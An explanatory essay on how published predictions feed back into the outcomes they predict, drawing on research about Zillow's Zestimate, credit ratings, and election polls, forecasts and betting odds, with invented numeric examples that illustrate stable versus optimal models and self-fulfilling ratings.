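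Malik and Manzoor used changes to Zillow's algorithm, as Fu and colleagues did, to measure the actual weight. They found an average of 15%, so a Zestimate $10,000 higher raised the expected sale price by $1,500. With that weight, the $30,000 error on the invented street would fall to $4,500 after one sale and $675 after two. They also offer some evidence of overconfidence. When Zillow updated its algorithm in June 2021, the average error fell from 4.36% to 3.41%, yet the range it displayed around each estimate widened from 22.69% to 24.66%. Zillow may have been correcting ranges that were too narrow, but it could have widened them for other reasons.

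The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Both find that the Zestimate moves prices and that prices move later Zestimates. However, the simulation by Fu and colleagues keeps people's responses fixed, so it can't show whether reliance grows as the reported error shrinks. The theory of growing reliance also has a problem, because 15% is a long way from 100%. Either reliance grows slowly or something limits it. Sellers also listen to agents and see what buyers offer, and Zillow often hides a Zestimate that is far from the listing price.

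A home-value estimate that distorts some prices may still leave people better off overall, because it can reduce harmful uncertainty about what a home is worth. *Unequal Impact of Zestimate on the Housing Market*, by Runshan Fu and four co-authors, examines this. According to NYU Stern's summary of the research, *Zillow's Zestimate*, the Zestimate raised sellers' profits by 4.36% and buyers' surplus, the value they get beyond the price they pay, by 5.94%. INFORMS, the journal's publisher, reports in *New Research Finds Zillow's Zestimate Reduces Uncertainty and Improves Outcomes* (2025) that low-income neighbourhoods gained the most, although the estimates are sometimes less accurate there.

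### Why the stable model may not be the most accurate

On the invented street, retraining with a weight below 100% leads to an estimate of $300,000, which is both stable and optimal. For events that either happen or don't, the stable estimate can be far from the optimal one.

Suppose a website publishes default risks for small firms, and lenders charge more interest when the published risk is higher. Among the safer firms, 20% would default after a published risk of 0%, and each ten-point increase in the published risk raises the default rate by five points. If the website starts by publishing 0% and repeatedly retrains on the resulting defaults, it will publish 20%, then 30%, then 35%, and eventually settle at 40%. The riskier firms respond in the same way, but 40% of them would default after a published risk of 0%.

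| Firms | Published risk | Share that default | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 0% (optimal) | 20% | 0.20 |
| Safer | 40% (stable) | 40% | 0.24 |
| Riskier | 0% | 40% | 0.40 |
| Riskier | 80% (stable) | 80% | 0.16 |
| Riskier | 100% (optimal) | 90% | 0.10 |

Both stable figures exactly match the default rate. The optimal figures are off by 20 and 10 points, but they have smaller squared errors because they push the firms towards outcomes that are easier to predict.

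Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these two ways of reducing error "learning" and "steering". If the website changes the safer firms' figure from 40% to 0%, its squared error on the existing data rises from 0.24 to 0.40, so it does worse at learning. But the new figure halves the firms' default rate, and this steering lowers the error to 0.20. They compare stable models to echo chambers because the data a stable model produces never contradict it.

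Developers can therefore check stability fairly easily by retraining the model on the data it has influenced and seeing whether it changes. To confirm that a model is optimal, Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, they would have to know how every alternative model would perform on the data that model would produce. Retraining won't generally find the optimal model either, and on the safer firms it moved steadily away from the optimum. The survey notes that a stable model is close to optimal under certain assumptions, and in examples like this one the gap between the two shrinks as the firms respond less to the score.

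### Who chooses the goal

For the riskier firms, the figure that leads to the fewest defaults has the largest error in the table, and the most accurate figure leads to the most defaults, so choosing between them does not seem to be a technical matter.

De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, argue that the literature on performative prediction treats the influence of predictions as a technical challenge, when influence is a basic condition of using such models. In their view, deciding what a model should achieve is a political choice that belongs to the people with a stake in the result, and institutions should keep adjusting their systems instead of seeking an equilibrium. They mention systems that score police officers for their risk of being involved in an adverse event. These systems exist to change how officers and supervisors behave,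 so removing their influence would defeat the purpose.

The theory partly addresses steering. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner connect it to the power of digital platforms. They review a measure called performative power, which is how much a platform can steer people through its predictions, and suggest that it could inform antitrust investigations. The loss also doesn't have to measure accuracy. If a city counted each default as a loss, the "optimal" model would be the one that led to the fewest defaults.

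In the example, though, that model would publish a risk of 0% for every firm. Lenders would soon notice that 40% of the riskier firms were defaulting and stop believing the figures, so the response that made 0% attractive would disappear. Fybish and Susnjak report a similar dilemma from the philosopher Donal Khosrowi. Developers who welcome a model's influence and let their values shape its predictions may damage its credibility, while those who try to cancel the influence may give up benefits it could have brought.

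The critics are right that no theorem can choose the loss. But they also want institutions to judge a model by whether it does better than current practice, and to do that an institution needs to know what would happen under each. The distribution map was meant to describe this, and political agreement about goals would not make it any easier to work out.

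## How credit ratings affect the borrowers they rate

A credit rating is a letter grade for the risk that a borrower will not repay. Investors have had published ratings since 1909, when John Moody brought out a book that graded most listed railroad bonds. Moody's, the agency he founded, uses a scale from Aaa, the top grade, to C, the lowest, and analysts call each step a notch. The agency's global scale measures expected loss, which is the chance of default multiplied by the share of the money that lenders would then lose. A bond with a 2% chance of default and a 40% loss after default has an expected loss of 0.8%. Human analysts decided all the ratings in this section except those in a mass upgrade in 2010, which followed a formula.

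### From a downgrade to a default

*The Real Effects of Credit Ratings* (Almeida, Cunha and colleagues, 2017) lists several ways a downgrade can harm a borrower. Some pension funds and banks are allowed to hold only bonds above a certain grade, so they have to sell bonds that fall below it. Banks and insurers that keep the bonds may have to set aside more capital against them. Clauses in loan contracts, called *rating triggers*, may raise the interest rate or let lenders demand their money back. Customers may also refuse to sign long-term contracts. *Feedback Effects of Credit Ratings* (Manso, 2011; journal version 2013) cites a 2002 Moody's survey in which 87.5% of firms reported having explicit triggers.

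Suppose a packaging company owes a bank $250 million and has to replace $250 million of bonds this year. It pays 5% interest on both debts while it has the higher of two grades. The cash it will have for interest is equally likely to be any amount from $24 million to $124 million, and the company defaults if the cash doesn't cover the interest. A rating agency gives the higher grade to firms with less than a 10% chance of default within the year, and the lower grade to all others.

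| What happens | Payments due | Chance of default |
|---|---|---|
| The company keeps the higher grade | $25 million | 1% |
| The agency downgrades it, and the bank adds two points to its rate | $30 million | 6% |
| Funds sell its bonds, and the new bonds cost 11% | $45 million | 21% |
| Trading partners demand $15 million in collateral | $60 million | 36% |

Either grade would be correct, just as three different forecasts were correct for the newspaper's bank. A 1% chance of default fits the higher grade, and a 36% chance fits the lower one.

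In September 2008, rating downgrades left the American insurer AIG needing money it could not raise. One of its subsidiaries had sold protection against losses on mortgage-related securities. Under the contracts, AIG had to hand over more collateral if the securities lost value or its own rating fell. On 15 September, the day Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy, Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch all downgraded AIG by two or three notches. AIG estimated that it would soon need more than $20 billion for extra collateral and payments on contracts that its trading partners could now end. The next day, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend it up to $85 billion.

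Rating agencies defend such downgrades by saying that they report weakness that already exists. AIG was already very weak. It had been handing over collateral for months as the securities fell in value, and it ended the year with a loss of about $99 billion. But the downgrades also made a huge sum due within days, which a private note with the same conclusion would not have done. Default statistics can't show how much this mattered, because the rescue kept AIG from defaulting.

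### An accurate agency can still choose badly

In December 2001, days after the collapse of Enron, an energy company with several rating triggers, S&P explained why it did not usually count triggers against a firm: "To lower a rating because we might lower it makes little sense". Manso replies that ignoring triggers makes ratings inaccurate, because two firms that differ only in their triggers will get the same rating but default at different times. S&P republished its explanation in 2004 with a correction, accepting that a rating could reflect triggers from the start.

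Manso's model has one firm and one rating agency. Everyone can see the firm's cash flow, which rises and falls at random. The firm pays more interest when its rating is lower. Its shareholders stop paying once the business is no longer worth keeping alive, and the firm then defaults. The agency aims only to estimate accurately the chance of default over a set period.

If the agency becomes stricter, the firm pays more interest, so its shareholders default sooner, at a higher level of cash flow. Earlier default makes the old ratings too generous, so the agency has to become stricter still to stay accurate. Because each side's response pushes the other in the same direction, Tarski's fixed-point theorem guarantees a most lenient and a strictest way of rating the firm that are both accurate, even when the responses are discontinuous. Manso calls these the soft and tough equilibria. They may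 coincide, and they always do if the firm's interest rate does not depend on its rating.

The tough and soft equilibria can also have very different bankruptcy costs. In one of Manso's examples, the firm's cash flow tends to return to a long-run average and bankruptcy destroys 20% of the firm's value. The expected cost of bankruptcy is then about 10% of the value of the firm's assets in the tough equilibrium and close to zero in the soft one. If random changes in cash flow are instead permanent, which is another standard assumption, there is only one equilibrium. Whether a real borrower has two accurate ratings therefore depends on details that are hard to check from outside.

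An agency that cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer the soft equilibrium. Manso suggests giving it a reason by having the firm pay it a small fee until the firm defaults. If the fee is far too small to tempt the agency into false ratings, the agency will still try to be accurate, but when more than one set of ratings would be accurate, it will choose the one that keeps the firm alive longest. This partly supports the usual arrangement, in which borrowers pay for their own ratings.

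A fee that encourages an agency to choose the more favourable of two accurate ratings also encourages it to give favourable ratings that are false, and it is difficult to keep the fee small enough to prevent this. Manso cites evidence that agencies gave unduly favourable ratings to large issuers of mortgage-backed securities, who brought them a lot of business. *Do Rating Agencies Benefit from Providing Higher Ratings?* (Beatty, Gillette and colleagues, 2019) examines the 2010 change in which Moody's and Fitch raised the ratings of many American municipal bonds, though the borrowers were no safer. Both agencies then earned larger fees and gained market share.

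Stress tests can instead push an agency toward the lower grade. After Enron, Moody's said it would check whether firms could survive if all their triggers went off. The packaging company might well fail such a test, since its chance of default would then be 36%. But failing does not show that the higher grade is wrong, because the triggers go off only if the agency downgrades the company.

Small shocks can have large effects when a firm has more than one accurate rating. Suppose the packaging company loses a customer, and its cash will now be between $14 million and $114 million. With the higher grade, its chance of default would be 11%, which is just too high for that grade. An accurate agency has to downgrade it, and the triggers then raise the chance to 46%, a jump analysts call a credit cliff. Of the total 45-point rise, the lost $10 million accounts for 10 points and the downgrade for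 35.

Competition between agencies can make things worse for a company, depending on which rating its contracts use when the agencies disagree. If they use the lower of two ratings, a downgrade by one agency can set off every trigger. That makes the other agency's higher rating wrong, so it has to downgrade the company too. Manso shows that only the tough equilibrium survives under such contracts, and only the soft one survives if contracts use the higher rating. He cites a review of 50 loan contracts with triggers, in which 22 used the highest rating, 20 the lowest and 8 an average.

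### Ratings as a way for lenders to coordinate

In Manso's model, the firm's business does not depend on its rating. He accepts that strict ratings might sometimes be better if the firm could change how it invests. In *Credit Ratings as Coordination Mechanisms*, Boot, Milbourn and Schmeits (2006) study a firm that can choose between a safe and a risky project. The interest rate lenders charge depends on which project they expect the firm to choose, and that rate affects the firm's choice.

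An invented example, in which safe loans carry no interest, shows how this can happen. A firm borrows $100 million. Its safe project is certain to return $130 million. Its risky project has an 80% chance of returning $135 million and a 20% chance of returning nothing, in which case the lenders lose everything.

If lenders expect the safe project, they ask for $100 million back. The firm would then keep $30 million from the safe project or an average of $28 million from the risky one, so it chooses the safe one, as the lenders expected. If lenders expect the risky project, they ask for $125 million back, because an 80% chance of $125 million is worth $100 million. The firm would then keep only $5 million from the safe project but an average of $8 million from the risky one, so it chooses the risky one, again as the lenders expected.

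No single small lender can change this, because each one's terms hardly affect the firm's choice. A public rating can, by giving many lenders the same expectation at once. The firm in the example chooses the safe project as long as it owes no more than $110 million in total. Lenders providing 60% of the money can keep the debt within that limit if they follow a high rating and charge less interest, even if the rest keep charging for a risk that no longer exists.

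Boot and colleagues also treat credit watch, in which an agency announces that it may soon change a rating, as an unwritten contract. The firm has time to take steps that protect its credit quality, and if it does, the agency can leave the rating alone. So when either of two ratings could turn out to be correct, an accurate agency can ask the firm to do what will make the higher one correct, and the prospect of a downgrade gives the firm a reason to do it.

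This depends on enough lenders following the rating, whether because they trust it or because rules require them to. Bayona, Peia and Vlahu tested the idea in *Credit ratings and investments* by comparing laboratory markets with and without a rating agency. When ratings could affect firms' success, they worked mainly by changing participants' beliefs about other investors, and much less by changing their beliefs about the firm. Even inflated ratings tended to improve results, because they helped participants coordinate their investments. This is good evidence for the mechanism, though the participants lacked the other information that professional lenders have.

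### When the rating changes and the borrower does not

Ratings usually fall because borrowers are getting weaker, so downgraded firms would do worse than others even if nobody read the ratings. The conference paper *Is There a Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Credit Rating* estimates that a downgrade to a highly speculative grade or below raises the chance of default within a year by at least 12.13%. This is the only direct estimate here of the last step in the loop, but it is hard to rely on. Agencies see confidential accounts and may downgrade firms for good reasons missing from researchers' data, which could produce the same pattern.

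Better evidence comes from occasions when ratings changed for reasons unrelated to the borrower. Regulations now rely on ratings, so Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2024), in *The Value of Ratings*, studied Moody's 1909 book, published when no rule or contract referred to a rating. Although most of the grades could be worked out from public information, yields rose on bonds graded lower than their market prices implied. (A bond's yield is the return that buyers demand, so it rises when the price falls.) The gap between buying and selling prices also narrowed for rated bonds, which suggests that ratings made traders less worried about dealing with someone better informed.

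On 26 April 1982, Moody's split its broad grades for all bonds at once and without warning, so an A bond became A1, A2 or A3. The borrowers had not changed. Kliger and Sarig (2000), in *The Information Value of Bond Ratings*, found that when the new grade was better than investors had expected, the firm's debt rose in value and its shares fell, while the value of the whole firm stayed the same. The opposite happened when the grade was worse than expected. Liu, Seyyed and Smith (1999), in *The Independent Impact of Credit Rating Changes*, also found a significant change in yields on the bonds that received lower grades in the split.

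Investors evidently learned something from the finer grades, but this is not the damaging loop in Manso's model, where a harsh rating makes costly bankruptcy more likely and so lowers the value of the whole firm. Perhaps the 1982 changes were too small to start such a loop, since moving from A2 to A3 rarely forces anyone to sell a bond or lets a lender call in a loan.

Moody's had long graded American municipal bonds on a separate scale, which measured how likely a local government was to need rescue by a higher one. In April and May 2010, it moved them to its global scale, using a formula based on past defaults and losses. The move raised the ratings of nearly 70,000 bond issues, worth $2.2 trillion, by up to three notches and left others unchanged. Cunha, Ferreira and Silva (2018), in *Can Credit Rating Agencies Affect Election Outcomes?*, quote Moody's as saying that this did "not reflect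 an improvement in credit quality". S&P did not change its ratings of the same municipalities.

*Credit Ratings and the Cost of Municipal Financing* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Israelsen, 2018) found that investors nevertheless accepted lower yields on the upgraded bonds. *Credit Ratings and the Cost of Municipal Financing (Digest summary)* (Houben, 2019) reports that the effect was greatest for bonds with larger upgrades. It was also stronger where small private investors were the likely buyers and where the borrower was less open about its finances. Beatty and colleagues report a cautious estimate by Cornaggia and colleagues that the lower grades on the old scale had cost municipalities an extra $1 billion in interest.

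Adelino, Cunha and Ferreira (2015), in *The Economic Effects of Public Financing*, compared upgraded municipalities with others for three years before and after the change. The upgraded municipalities' yields on new bonds fell by about 10 basis points (0.10 percentage points) more. On an average issue of $4.5 million, that saves only $4,500 a year. But upgraded municipalities increased the size of their issues by about 11% more than the others did. When they compared whole counties, the gap in yields was 32 to 42 basis points, and local government employment grew about 6% more where every municipality had an upgrade than where none did.

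The estimates for the wider economy are less believable. Private employment grew about 3% more in upgraded counties, but only about 1% more when the comparison is limited to municipalities that Moody's rated. Total wages grew about 10% more, which seems far too much to result from modest savings on interest and a few extra public jobs. The upgraded counties may have been recovering from the recession faster for other reasons, although the two groups had followed similar paths beforehand. In the 2017 version, Adelino and colleagues estimated that each extra dollar of spending raised local income by $1.90, and that each job cost $20,000 a year.

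Not everyone agrees that the upgrades lowered borrowing costs. Kriz and Xiao (2017), in *The impact of rating recalibration on municipal bond yield spreads*, found that yields on Aaa, Aa and A municipal bonds rose by about 15 basis points relative to risk-free bonds. However, they tracked yields by grade, and when a recalibration moves weaker bonds into the Aa group, that group's average yield can rise even if no bond's yield does. Comparing upgraded bonds with bonds that kept their grades avoids this problem, so the evidence for lower costs seems stronger.

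*Are investors fixated on credit ratings?* raises a different objection. Moody's had discussed the change as early as 2002 and published the formula before applying it, so investors could have worked out most of the new grades themselves. On this view, their reaction shows a fixation on ratings rather than a response to news. This makes the episode a more useful test of the ratings' influence, because borrowers' costs changed even though the new grades came from a mechanical rule and, as Moody's said, contained almost no new information.

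Voters may have reacted as well. Cunha and colleagues found that in elections to the House of Representatives, the party in office gained about 2% in vote share for each additional 10% of a district's local governments that were upgraded. The effect was stronger in states where searches for "credit rating" surged. Some of their other figures are hard to believe, such as a 28% gain for mayors in California. The faster growth in upgraded places may also explain part of the effect on votes.

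The best test of how downgrades affect borrowers uses the *sovereign ceiling*, the agencies' practice of rarely rating a company above its home country's government. Downgrading a government therefore often lowers the ratings of the country's strongest companies, while slightly weaker companies, already below the ceiling, can keep theirs. Almeida and colleagues compared 73 companies rated at or above their government with similar companies rated below it, in the year of a sovereign downgrade.

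Companies at the ceiling cut investment from 26.6% to 17.7% of their capital, while the others cut it by 2.6 percentage points. Companies at the ceiling also cut new borrowing from 7.5% to 2.4% of their assets, compared with a fall of 2.3 points among the others, though the statistical evidence for this is weaker. Their bond yields rose by 34 basis points more than those of the other companies within three months, and by 61 more within six, according to *The Real Effects of Credit Ratings*, Gillum's (2017) summary of the study.

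Almeida and colleagues matched companies on size and dependence on government, among other things, which makes it less likely that the gap arose because a country's troubles are harder on its largest or best-connected companies. Gillum also reports that no such gap appeared when governments had budget trouble without a downgrade. The exact figures are uncertain because there were so few companies, but the direction is easier to trust because the stronger companies suffered more. Adelino and Ferreira (2014) found the same pattern among banks. After a sovereign downgrade, banks at the ceiling cut lending more than other banks did, and they also cut lending to foreign borrowers, whose own economies had not caused the problem.

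### The dispute over euro-area governments

These studies bear on an argument that began in Europe in 2010. That April, S&P cut Greek government debt below investment grade, the level many funds require. Moody's did the same to Portugal in July 2011, and in January 2012 S&P downgraded nine euro-area governments at once, including France's. Critics said the agencies were deepening the crisis by frightening lenders away from governments that could otherwise have repaid their debts. Leonardo Domenici, a member of the European Parliament, complained in 2012 that the agencies had "gained too much influence". The European Union later restricted the dates on which they could publish sovereign ratings.

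The agencies replied that their job was to give investors reliable information, and that the weakness existed before they reported it. For Greece this is largely right. In October 2009 a new government revealed that the year's budget deficit would be over 12% of national income, more than three times the figure reported that spring. Yields on ten-year Greek bonds then rose from under 5% to about 12% by the end of 2010, a rise of some 700 basis points, compared with changes of 10 to 40 for the upgrades of American municipalities. Ratings alone are unlikely to explain a rise of that size, although a downgrade past a threshold during a panic could move yields much more than an upgrade in a calm market.

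The critics were right that rules could turn a downgrade into a loss of funding. The European Central Bank lent to banks against government bonds only if the bonds were rated highly enough. Further downgrades could have made Greek bonds ineligible, giving banks a strong reason to sell them. The central bank suspended the requirement for Greek debt in May 2010 and for Portuguese debt in 2011. This removed one way a downgrade could reduce funding, without asking the agencies to change their opinions.

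The agencies' defence is weaker for Spain and Italy. In July 2012, Mario Draghi, the president of the European Central Bank, promised to do whatever it took to preserve the euro, and yields on both countries' bonds fell sharply before their public finances had improved much. Fear of default seems to have been raising their borrowing costs, which made default more likely. If so, either a low rating or a higher one might have proved accurate, and the agencies could not defend the low one by its accuracy alone. But many investors were worried before the downgrades, and nobody knows what yields would have been without them.

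## How polls, forecasts and betting odds affect elections

Elections are easier to study than debt crises because they happen on fixed dates and officials count the votes. But the count gives only totals, which a published poll can change in several ways at once. People carried out all the polls in this section and designed the statistical models that produced the win probabilities. The betting odds come from traders.

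### Several effects in one result

Suppose a poll puts candidate A ahead of candidate B. Some voters may switch to A (the bandwagon effect) and others to B (the underdog effect), and Simon studied both effects. If a third candidate, C, looks sure to lose, C's supporters may vote tactically for whichever of A and B they dislike less. Supporters of any candidate may stay at home because the result looks settled. The poll can also affect people who never see it, if donors, parties or reporters respond by moving their money, effort or attention.

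These effects can hide one another. In an invented town with 12,500 eligible voters, 5,200 people would vote for A and 4,800 for B if there were no poll, which gives A 52% on a turnout of 80%. A newspaper then publishes a poll showing A on 52%. Because of the poll, 120 of B's supporters switch to A, and 250 of A's original supporters don't vote because they think A can win without them. A now gets 5,070 votes and B gets 4,680, which is still 52% to 48%, although the poll changed what 370 people did. An observer might notice the abstentions because turnout has dropped to 78%, but couldn't detect the switching from the totals.

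*Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) describes a standard formula for the decision to vote. A person votes if P × B + D is greater than C, where P is the chance of casting the deciding vote, B is the benefit if the preferred candidate wins, D is the sense of civic duty and C is the cost of voting. A poll that shows a close race raises P.

The statistician Andrew Gelman argues in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020) that P can matter even though it is tiny in any large electorate, because B can be very large for voters who care about the whole country. If a voter thinks A's victory would be worth $50 to each of 300 million people, B is $15 billion, and a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding the election is worth $1,500. A poll that made the race look ten times less likely to be decided by one vote would cut that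 to $150.

### Voting after the result is known

Until a reform in 2005, voters in French overseas territories west of the mainland, such as Martinique and French Polynesia, could learn who had won a presidential election before they voted. Their polling stations were still open when television channels announced the mainland's exit polls. They now vote on the Saturday, a day before the mainland. Morton, Muller and colleagues (2015), in *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting*, compared these territories with French territories further east, which had always voted before the results came out.

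Between the 2002 and 2007 elections, average turnout rose from 46% to 65% in the western territories and from 55% to 64% in the eastern ones. Morton and colleagues estimate that turnout had been about 11 percentage points lower because voters knew the exit polls (6 to 18 points, depending on the model). They found no significant change in turnout at parliamentary elections, in which each territory chooses its own members regardless of how the mainland votes. This result makes it less likely that people in the western territories had simply become keener to vote.

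This is strong evidence that people stay at home when a result is settled, but ordinary polls leave far more doubt about the outcome. The French announcements were typically within 0.3 points of each candidate's final share. The western territories also had only about 1.5% of French voters, so their votes could almost never change the result. The 11-point drop in turnout there amounted to less than 0.2% of the national electorate, so it had little effect on who became president.

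Morton and colleagues also found signs of a bandwagon effect. Before the reform, a candidate with a bigger lead on the mainland tended to have a bigger lead in the western territories, and afterwards the relationship reversed. They can't tell whether voters switched to the winner or the winner's supporters were keener to turn out. The evidence is thin, because their data include only four rounds of voting after the reform.

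A 2011 study by Marc Meredith and Neil Malhotra of California's 2008 presidential primary compared small precincts where everyone had to vote by post with precincts where people could wait until election day. Candidates who had dropped out by election day did better in the postal precincts, and Barack Obama, then the front-runner, did worse. People who could wait evidently avoided voting for candidates who were no longer running. Obama's better result in the other precincts might be a bandwagon effect, but late voters also had more time to learn about him.

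### Telling voters that a race is close

Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2017), in *Identifying the Effect of Election Closeness on Voter Turnout*, used daily counts of postal votes in Geneva for 52 Swiss national referendums. The last national poll usually came out 11 days before the vote, when people could already send in their ballots. If the poll was one standard deviation closer, or roughly eight points more for the losing side, turnout was about 0.4 percentage points higher on each of the next three days. Turnout was no higher before the poll came out, although it should have been if the closer referendums were simply about more exciting questions.

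Campaigns also reacted to close polls. Newspapers carried more political advertisements afterwards, but the increase appeared only after three days, too late to explain the first extra votes.

National polls on Swiss referendums became widely available only in 1998. Until then, people had to judge national opinion largely from those around them. When a referendum was one standard deviation closer, turnout was 1.7 percentage points higher in typical municipalities, but only 0.7 points higher in those whose votes were a poor guide to the country's. Once polls were available, the same difference in closeness went with turnout about 2.5 points higher in both groups.

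Higher turnout doesn't change the vote shares if both sides respond equally to a closer poll. Bursztyn and colleagues therefore simulated a second poll that looked closer only to people on the losing side, and the extra votes would have reversed two referendums. In another simulation, newspapers in ten of the 26 cantons gave the real polls more coverage to rouse the losing side, which would have reversed five. Both results depend on the extra information reaching mainly one side, which the researchers assumed but did not observe.

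Experiments with American voters have often found no effect on turnout. In *One in a Million*, Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2020) showed some people a poll with a close race and others a poll with a less close one. The polls changed people's beliefs about the race without changing their turnout. A much larger trial during the 2014 elections for governor also found little relationship between how close people thought the race was and whether they voted. Gerber and colleagues caution that the strength of their evidence depends on assumptions about how the polls changed beliefs.

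Bursztyn and colleagues point out that the experiment measured those beliefs two weeks before the election. By the time people voted, both groups may have heard the same news and reached the same view. A voter in Geneva, by contrast, could act on a poll the next day.

The way a message arrives may also matter. Westwood and colleagues mention earlier trials in which polls showing a closer race raised turnout among people reached by telephone, while postcards had no effect, perhaps because people didn't read them. In *Messages Designed to Increase Perceived Electoral Closeness Increase Turnout*, Biggers, Hendry and Huber (2024) found that such messages did raise turnout. They also argue that some earlier trials compared messages about closeness with messages about something else, so differences in wording could have hidden the effect of closeness.

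The Swiss and American results might both be right for another reason. A private message about a poll changes one person's estimate, but a poll in the news can also change what that person's friends talk about and how hard the campaigns work. Gelman mentions both as ways that an expected close result could raise turnout. An experiment that sends different polls to different people in the same state can't detect these effects, because all its participants experience the same campaign.

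### Polls about policies

In *Are public opinion polls self-fulfilling prophecies?*, Rothschild and Malhotra (2014) showed 234 Americans a poll figure for public support for each of three policies: withdrawing troops from Afghanistan, signing more free-trade agreements and using public money for election campaigns. They chose each figure at random between 20% and 80%. Participants then estimated how likely they would be to vote for the policy in a referendum. Those who saw 80% support gave estimates about 8 points higher than those who saw 20%.

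The difference was 13.5 points for free trade. Support for free trade didn't follow party lines, and more people were undecided about it. The differences for troops and campaign funding were 6.3 and 3.5 points, too small to distinguish from zero with so few participants.

Rothschild and Malhotra conclude that polls can produce cascades of opinion, but judging by their figures, a cascade would probably soon fade. Support changed by 8 points when the poll result people saw differed by 60, a slope of about 0.14. A poll that overstated support by 10 points would therefore raise real support by about 1.4 points. If the next poll accurately reported the higher figure, support would then be only about 0.2 points above its baseline. Even for free trade, the excess would shrink from 10 points to 2.3 and then to 0.5. The experiment showed each figure once and measured opinions immediately, so people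 who see the same poll many times may respond differently.

LSE's *The problem of feedback loops* (2018) describes a study in which people who saw polls on various issues ended up with much the same opinions as people who did not. On vaccination, however, people who changed their view of what others thought tended to move towards the majority. Polls seem to change opinions on some issues, but seldom by enough to create the majority they report.

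### Win probabilities and vote shares

A forecaster can publish the same polling data as an expected share of the vote or as a chance of winning, and the chance of winning is usually much further from 50%. Gelman gives the example of a candidate on 52% with a standard error of two points. That candidate has an 84% chance of winning the popular vote, though newspapers would once have called the race a statistical dead heat.

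Westwood and colleagues showed one or both kinds of forecast to 4,151 Americans. The two forecasts in the table describe the same imaginary Senate race.

| Forecast shown | Average share of the vote people expected | Average chance of winning people reported |
|---|---|---|
| 55% of the vote | 56.5% | 59.6% |
| 87% chance of winning | 64.6% | 69.9% |

Nate Silver, an election forecaster, objected that people in the experiment who saw win probabilities were underconfident. The last column supports this, since people who saw a win probability of 87% reported only about 70%. But people who saw the vote share were even less confident. Seeing the win probability gave people a better idea of who would win but a worse idea of the margin.

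To test whether forecasts affect turnout, Westwood and colleagues had 1,171 people play a voting game in teams. A vote cost $1, and players gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it didn't. When the forecast chance of winning was 20 points away from even, 3.4% fewer people voted, and at 40 points away, 6.9% fewer did. The forecast vote share had no detectable effect on turnout.

That difference is easy to overstate, because the estimated drops in voting were similar, at 0.17 points for win probabilities and 0.13 for vote shares for each point away from 50%. The vote-share estimate is much less certain, partly because vote shares in the game stayed between 40% and 60%. Win probabilities may keep more people from voting mainly because they move so much further from 50%.

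Players on leading and trailing teams reacted similarly, so a forecast would hurt one candidate only if more of that candidate's supporters saw it. Westwood and colleagues think this may have happened in 2016. Forecasts that year gave Hillary Clinton a 70% to 99% chance of winning, and the websites that published them had mostly left-leaning audiences.

Oleg Urminsky, who ran similar experiments with Lucy Shen, doubts that the effect matters much in a real campaign. Four of their studies, with 854 participants in total, asked about voting, and the type of forecast had no significant effect on whether people said they would vote. Many people decide whether to vote before they see any forecast. Urminsky also notes that win probabilities mislead people least in close races, where a few abstentions could change the result. Westwood and colleagues reply that saying you will vote takes no effort.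 In their own survey, about 93% of people said they would, which left little room for a forecast to change the answer. The game did charge people $1 to vote, but paying $1 in an online game is not much like voting in an election either.

The possible damage to a candidate depends heavily on how many people follow forecasts. Gelman supposes that forecasts make their followers 5% less likely to vote and that two-thirds of those followers are Democrats. If one voter in ten followed forecasts, the Democratic margin would fall by about 0.17 points, slightly less than the 0.2 points by which Clinton lost Michigan. If half of all voters followed them, it would fall by about 0.83 points, more than her deficit in each of Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. Gelman says he doesn't know whether forecasts can swing an election, which seems right.

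Some evidence suggests that an automated forecast can influence other forecasts. On election night in 2018, the website FiveThirtyEight's live model wrongly raised the Republicans' chance of winning the House of Representatives to 60%, based on partial vote counts. The Republicans' odds on PredictIt, a betting market, then rose above 50%, and yields on US government bonds briefly rose by 2 to 4 basis points. Westwood and colleagues treat this as a sign of the forecast's influence, though some traders may have misread the same counts themselves.

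The researchers who ran the survey experiments did not attribute their figures to an AI system. Westwood and colleagues credited theirs to "a prominent group of statisticians", and Rothschild and Malhotra said theirs combined the best available polls. People might trust the same number more or less if it came from an AI system, so the effects of AI forecasts may be larger or smaller than those measured in these experiments.

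### Betting odds as a shared reference point

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents looks like a 60% chance. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) uses a benchmark in which the price is the average of traders' beliefs, weighted by how much money each trader has. One trader with $100,000 who believes the chance is 70% would then count as much as a hundred traders with $1,000 each who believe it is 50%, and the price would be 60 cents. A newspaper reader who sees that price can't tell whether it reflects many people's views or one person's.

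In *Price as Focal Point*, Nechepurenko (2026) argues that a visible price can change an election by giving people something to coordinate around. Donors with private doubts about a candidate may keep giving until they see from a public price that other donors may have doubts too. After Joe Biden's debate with Donald Trump in June 2024, the odds of Biden withdrawing on the betting market Polymarket rose from about 19% to about 50% by the following day. But donors, party leaders and reporters could all watch the debate for themselves. Nechepurenko accepts that researchers have not yet separated the influence of the odds from everything else, and calls the size of the effect an open question.

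The paper also predicts that lasting price changes will influence people more than brief ones. The debate raised the price of a Trump contract by 11 cents, but only 2 cents of the rise remained four hours later. The price rose by almost the same amount after the attempt to assassinate Trump in July, and that rise lasted. The paper's index therefore predicts that the July rise would affect donors and reporters much more. However, some of the index's inputs are assumptions, and Nechepurenko does not measure what donors or reporters did.

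The paper also claims that donors and party leaders respond to odds far more than voters do. It cites Rothschild and Malhotra in support, but their experiment tested a general sample of Americans and did not compare them with donors or party leaders.

Betting odds may be less reliable than they look. According to Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025), Josh Clinton and TzuFeng Huang found that the same contract had different prices in different markets in 2024. On 62 of the 65 days before the election, the prices of contracts on Trump and Kamala Harris did not add up to $1 as they should have.

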